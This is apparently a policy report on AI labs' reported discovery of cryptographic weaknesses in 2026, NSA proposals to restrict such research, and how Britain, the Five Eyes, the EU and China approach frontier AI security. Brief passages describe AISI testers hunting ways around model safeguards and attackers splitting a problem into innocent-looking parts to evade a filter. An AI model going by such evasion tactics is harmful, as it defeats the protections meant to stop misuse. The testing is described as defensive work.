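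The administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and the sources gave no date for OpenAI's pause. No company has confirmed on the record that it paused or that the NSA asked it to.

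Caputo and colleagues give a day-by-day account of the confusing week in which the matter became public. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. The same day, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused possible breakthroughs in code-breaking. On Wednesday the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for the move to post-quantum encryption to speed up immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the call. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, still lost more than a fifth of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). On Thursday The New York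 Times reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the flaws promptly to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

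The statement doesn't mention a pause. The closest commitment is a promise to strengthen safeguards on both commercial and internal models so that they do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the same paragraph, however, the companies carefully disagree with the NSA while publicly cooperating with it. They defend testing as best practice and cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

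The evidence is therefore solid that the companies found weaknesses, told the government and held back the details. Reports of the pause come from several news organizations, citing unnamed sources who broadly agree. VandeHei's claim that the companies could break encryption with enough computing power goes further than anything the companies have said publicly.

### Clearances, limits on users and a first look

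The day after the joint statement, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would go beyond the pause. Its two sources described three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would have to limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.

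The sources said the NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the government intended them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. They are therefore ideas under discussion, and could change or be dropped. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement. Constantin (2026) noted in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that no one had previously reported Google's pause.

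In 2025 Anthropic wanted security clearances so that its staff could read government secrets, but the NSA's rule would require clearances before staff could continue the company's own research. Clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens, so a developer would have to seek exemptions or take foreign cryptographers off the work. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. Even American staff might wait six to eight months for clearance.

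It is also unclear which legal power would support such a rule. Reuters noted that clearances usually apply to people doing sensitive work for the government, and that officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Contract terms could bind only the developers that sell to the Pentagon. Export controls might reach further, because US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department relied on that idea in June, when it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models. The department, which has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

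The limits on users would probably change least, because the companies have already promised something similar. These limits are hard to apply because an honest engineer checking her bank's encryption asks much the same questions as someone trying to break it. A blunt filter would refuse both, and an expert attacker could split the problem into innocent-looking parts to get past it.

A first look raises a different problem, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it learns of a flaw first, it could warn everyone or quietly exploit the flaw. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, as quoted by Wheatley. Reuters did not report any limit on how long the NSA could withhold a finding from the people who need to fix the affected systems.

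Altman was more accepting. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case. He did not explicitly endorse clearances, and OpenAI's joint statement the day before had defended continued testing. His view fits the commercial interests of OpenAI, which is trying to sell more AI to national security agencies, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

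### The encryption fights of the 1990s

According to Reuters, a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. Early in that decade, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. Officials generally allowed exports only of products with short keys, which a determined attacker could break by trying every possible key. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for three years after copies spread abroad, though prosecutors never charged him. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting the government recover the keys.

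These policies mostly collapsed. Programmers abroad wrote strong encryption themselves, and American companies complained of lost sales. A federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, in the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program. The government moved the controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996 and relaxed most of them in 2000. But the policies left weak "export-grade" encryption in software for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on it.

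| | Controls of the 1990s | Proposals reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | Encryption products and code leaving the country | Research on breaking encryption, and its results |
| Apparent aim | Keep foreigners' messages readable | Keep new attacks from rivals while defenders upgrade |
| Who feels them | Exporters, and academics who publish code | Developers' staff and users |
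| Legal basis | Published export rules | Unknown |
| Result | Largely abandoned by 2000 | Undecided |

The comparison is a fair warning about enforcement, but the old controls weakened everyone's security by keeping strong encryption from people who wanted it. The new controls could improve security for a while by restricting code-breaking. They would also be easier to apply at first, because the strongest code-breaking research in 2026 seems to depend on a handful of companies' unreleased models, whereas anybody with a personal computer could write an encryption program in 1993.

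A closer match dates from 1974, when IBM researchers working on what became the US government's encryption standard discovered a powerful mathematical attack on ciphers of that kind, now known as differential cryptanalysis. IBM strengthened its design against the attack and, at the NSA's urging, kept the method secret. The secrecy lasted about 16 years and probably did some good, but two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently found the method without the help of AI and published it around 1990.

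### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

Soghoian mainly objects that the plan cannot work. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Industry leaders and independent experts also argue that research controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). Weights have to be stolen from the company that holds them, but capable researchers anywhere can discover a theorem independently. The government's warning may also have helped rivals by revealing that there was something to find.

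One of Reuters' sources said the pause had lost Anthropic nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The pause has used up less of that lead than these figures suggest, because the 90 days refer to models in general, and the companies have kept improving their models while the cryptography work waits. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model would also still have to apply it to the right problem. Even so, the estimate makes it hard to believe that a pause could keep the methods from China for years.

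The NSA's caution makes sense even if it delays new attacks by months rather than years. Replacing encryption is slow, and every new attack favors the attacker until the replacement is in place. Anthropic and OpenAI, among the best-equipped companies in the world, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a method becomes available, and later upgrades don't protect what they have already collected. Even a six-month delay could keep some of that traffic secret until it no longer matters.

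The risk of theft strengthens the argument. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and he noted that the labs "secure and police themselves". A method for breaking a cipher, like the training secrets Amodei described in 2025, may be short enough for one employee to memorize, which makes it nearly the hardest kind of secret for developers' defenses to protect. Developers asked for government help because they could not be sure of stopping the most capable states, so they are in a weak position to insist that such a discovery is safe with them.

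This argument supports tightly controlling what researchers have already found more than it supports halting their research. The lattice attack that Anthropic announced on November 30 concerned the post-quantum standards, which the NSA wants everybody to adopt quickly. Independent cryptographers could examine it and conclude that it was impractical. If those standards do contain a serious flaw, researchers need to find it before banks and governments finish moving to them, and fewer people would be looking if only cleared Americans could do the work. The companies' approach of continuing to test, reporting to the government and withholding details meets that need better than a halt does.

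On the evidence so far, a short hold on publication is easy to defend, but a permanent clearance rule is much harder. The merits of the first-look proposal depend on what the NSA would do with the findings. If it had to pass each one by a fixed date to the people who can repair the affected systems, the companies would be giving up little beyond what they already share voluntarily. Without that duty, they would be giving the NSA an advantage over their own customers, many of whom are foreign and would have good reason to take their business elsewhere.

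## How have governments outside the United States responded?

The companies addressed their public requests to Washington, but state attackers can also target their offices, customers and data centers abroad. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's main models, has its headquarters in London. The British government has been one of the most open foreign governments about its dealings with frontier developers. It mostly offers them testing, in which officials learn what a model can do and look for ways around its safeguards. One British program aims to protect model weights from theft, but the government was still collecting ideas for it when it announced the program in January 2026.

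### Britain's agreements with three developers

In 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are voluntary and have no legal force.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mainly with public services, science and start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on February 13, 2025, three weeks before the company sent the White House its eight security requests. The memorandum also continues Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Its closest reference to protecting the company is a shared interest in "securing the supply chain for advanced AI", which might mean checking chips for tampering or only making sure that Britain can buy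 enough of them.

OpenAI's agreement followed on July 21. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and AISI may develop a "technical information sharing programme". The programme would cover models' capabilities and risks, so OpenAI would presumably provide most of the information. The government could also warn OpenAI about spies, but the memorandum doesn't mention such warnings.

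The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on December 11, runs for 36 months and commits neither side to spend anything. It gives AISI priority access to the company's frontier models, along with information on signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. Google DeepMind will also help the government explore how AI could find and fix threats to the country's networks. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described the deal as "foundational security and safety research".

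Under the Google text, taking part will also neither help nor hurt the company's bids for government work. American developers have no such assurance about bids for Pentagon work.

None of the three agreements, then, covers protecting a company's models from theft. Officials and companies may have discussed the subject privately.

### What British agencies offer, and what they want

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps developers mainly by attacking their models' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI give its testers access, the testers look for ways to make a model do what it should refuse, and the companies use the results to repair the safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. AISI published this account on September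 13, 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, and the American CAISI did similar work.

"Model security" in this sense has little to do with preventing theft of the model's weights. A foreign intelligence service that has copied the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so stronger safeguards would hardly slow it down. The testing could help prevent theft indirectly if it shows that outsiders can hijack an AI agent that the developer also uses inside its own network.

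Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's counterpart to the NSA. It has worked with AISI on advice for developers that invite the public to report ways around their safeguards. The two bodies warned that handling these reports can take a lot of work and that developers need good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

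AISI's standing rose in April 2026, when it found that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported that Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for AISI, said many countries wanted to learn from its work.

That October, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also set aside £130 million for AI cyber defense in a package worth more than £600 million, according to Stan (2026), *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to spread AI's benefits, build up British AI firms and keep the country safe. The government said it was worried about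 attacks on infrastructure, public services and businesses, and it gave no figure for protecting developers' model weights.

Two other British plans concern attacks that use AI. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* reports that the NCSC and the technology department have asked frontier developers, among others, to help build Cyber Shield, a national defense in which AI agents would find weaknesses at machine speed. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government was planning changes to the law and a new form of incident response for AI security threats. The second plan could be useful to a developer if the responders also help AI companies under attack.

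OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to a government programme, AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI act as intended and had more than £27 million in total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Britain's research on protecting weights

Apart from this testing, the UK's technology department, AISI and the NCSC have a joint program that will "drive research and development on cutting-edge methods to protect model weights", according to the government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026). The government published the document on January 29 and asked AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and universities for their views by February 28.

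The first of its eight possible research areas, cross-domain solutions, bears most directly on the problem RAND thought hardest, which is serving a model to the public without exposing its weights. A cross-domain solution is one or more devices that sit between a trusted network and a less trusted one and pass only approved kinds of data. Governments use them to move files in and out of secret systems. For an AI model, such a device might let questions in and short answers out while blocking anything that looks like model weights. Existing products were not designed for a model serving large numbers of people at once, so officials wanted to know whether the devices could do this without slowing the service down.

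Two other areas deal with the machines. One is attestation, or proof that a computer is running exactly the approved hardware settings, software and weights, so that an intruder cannot swap any of them unnoticed. The other is monitoring of the fast links between AI chips, where ordinary security tools detect little. The list also includes confidential computing, for which Anthropic had asked NIST to write standards, and defenses against attempts to extract a model by querying it.

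The British program starts with research into the missing technology, whereas the Action Plan's passage on high-security data centers does not. The program's officials also asked who would buy better protection and how much investment the threat justified.

The announcement had no budget, and the government stressed that it was neither a purchase nor a funding competition. Replies could run to five pages plus annexes and had to be unclassified, which limited what a developer could reveal about its weaknesses. The government said it would use the replies to shape pilot projects and might publish a summary. It does not appear to have announced a pilot or summary by early December 2026.

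Britain also has a voluntary code of practice for AI security. It is based on guidelines that agencies from 18 countries endorsed in November 2023, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. After a consultation, the government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. The code's baseline requirements help much more against common attacks than against a determined intelligence service.

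### OpenAI's terms for host countries

A government that hosts a developer's data center is more directly involved in protecting the model weights than one that only tests models. It controls the police, the electricity supply and the laws that apply to the site. It could also seize the site, as Amodei had warned.

OpenAI for Countries, a program launched in 2025, helps other governments build AI data centers with the company. The first project it announced was in Abu Dhabi. In a short paper on the program's security, OpenAI keeps nearly all of the protection in its own hands:

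- It decides who gets access to its systems, intellectual property and models, and says no person or organization will get in "without our direct approval". Read literally, that covers the host's own officials.
- It runs the security of the models, including protection built into the hardware, and defenses against insiders, compromised suppliers and physical attack.
- It assesses the risk of each new model before deployment, and notes that some models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A country could therefore pay for a data center and not receive OpenAI's most capable model.

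In the paper, OpenAI asks partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data center project in the United States. It doesn't ask them to guard the data centers they host, vet workers or pass on warnings from their intelligence agencies. It does consult the US government, including the officials who run export controls. Individual contracts may well include security terms, since a large data center in a foreign country almost certainly needs local police.

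Keeping control makes sense for a company that cannot be sure of its host, but the host's security service may be the only body able to check a local technician's background or notice that a foreign agent has rented an office next door. The paper doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if a court or minister in the host country ordered it to let officials in. Hardware protection would help in that case, because officials who seized the machines might find only encrypted weights. But few attackers are harder for such hardware to resist than an owner with unlimited time and physical access.

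### What the Five Eyes have told developers

The Five Eyes agencies have jointly published a good deal on AI and on technology companies' security, but none of it sets up the joint monitoring of rivals' AI that Anthropic requested.

Their advice to developers goes back to the 2023 guidelines for companies that provide AI systems. In the version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), the agencies urged providers to design security in from the start and take responsibility for what happens to customers. In October 2024 the partners launched Secure Innovation, shared advice for young technology companies on threats "particularly those from nation-state actors", according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024). Of the joint publications, this comes closest to the companies' fear of spies, though it is for any start-up and came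 out before Anthropic made its request.

Other papers address the subject indirectly. The partners' *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) includes advice on protecting model weights, according to SecurityWeek, though it was not written for frontier developers. In May 2025 agencies from four of the five countries, all but Canada, issued advice on securing the data used to train and run AI, according to CyberExperts' *Global powers unite to fortify AI models against cyber threats*. A frontier developer can use all of this advice but would probably know most of it already.

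By 2026 the Five Eyes partners were more worried about the harm AI could do to others than about the security of AI developers. In June the heads of their cybersecurity agencies told business leaders that frontier models would transform hacking within months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* recommends familiar measures, such as patching faster and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

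Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney on August 25 and 26. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they promised closer work with industry, including "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which features of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. They warned at length about hostile states that attack infrastructure and exploit suppliers, but offered AI developers no help in resisting them.

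Two weeks later the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their advisory on distillation without a foreign partner. Kelley reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Foreign partners often co-sign such advisories, so their absence is a little surprising, but it may only reflect that the victims were all American companies.

The Five Eyes governments already share intercepted communications, so they could be monitoring Chinese laboratories together without disclosing it. Anthropic wanted AI developers to take part, but no public document shows that a U.S. partner's agency has let them.

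Australia has been the most visible of the smaller partners. On April 1, 2026, it published a memorandum with Anthropic that ties the company's cooperation to the National AI Plan's aims of capturing AI's benefits, spreading them and keeping Australians safe (Australian Government, 2026). In May it agreed to exchange information and testing methods with Britain, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada and New Zealand signed the June statement, but it is unclear whether either offers developers anything of its own.

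### The European Union and France

The European Union has mostly imposed requirements on developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and must report serious breaches such as the theft of weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

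The EU's approach resembles what OpenAI proposed for the United States in June 2026, a legal duty to protect model weights with no promise of intelligence in return. The EU would find it hard to promise intelligence because it has no equivalent of the NSA and its treaties leave national security to each member country. A warning about a spy would normally come from a national agency.

As a French company, Mistral could use a government scheme that American developers lack. The scheme protects France's scientific and technical potential by letting public and private laboratories have sensitive premises designated as restricted zones, where a ministry reviews each person who wants to work. Foreigners can be approved, whereas most American security clearances require citizenship. Mistral does not appear to have said whether it uses the scheme. It may see less need for such protection than Anthropic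 or OpenAI, because it publishes the weights of many of its models. Its best-known tie to the French state is a commercial agreement for the armed forces ministry to use its models.

### China's tighter grip

Chinese authorities have reportedly gone much further in guarding AI researchers, and the researchers have had less say in it. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, fearing that the travelers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, whom they had met.

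Weeks later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's parent was holding their passports, and that officials in DeepSeek's home province were screening investors who wanted to meet its leaders. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and The Information's does not make clear how much of the pressure on employees came from the state and how much from their employer.

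Some of China's legal powers are public. In 2023 it broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, even if they are not formally secret. Since 2020 it has restricted exports of certain AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms, which it added to its list while the United States was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app. A 2017 law obliges organizations and citizens to support the country's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer cannot choose to avoid involvement with the security services.

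These measures protect people and methods more than weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of major models for anyone to download, but the engineers who trained them know which experiments failed and how the company saved computing power. Amodei was worried about the same kind of knowledge when he spoke of secrets a few lines long. Travel limits may well keep some of it in China, but they also keep researchers away from foreign colleagues and give talented people a reason to leave before the rules tighten further.
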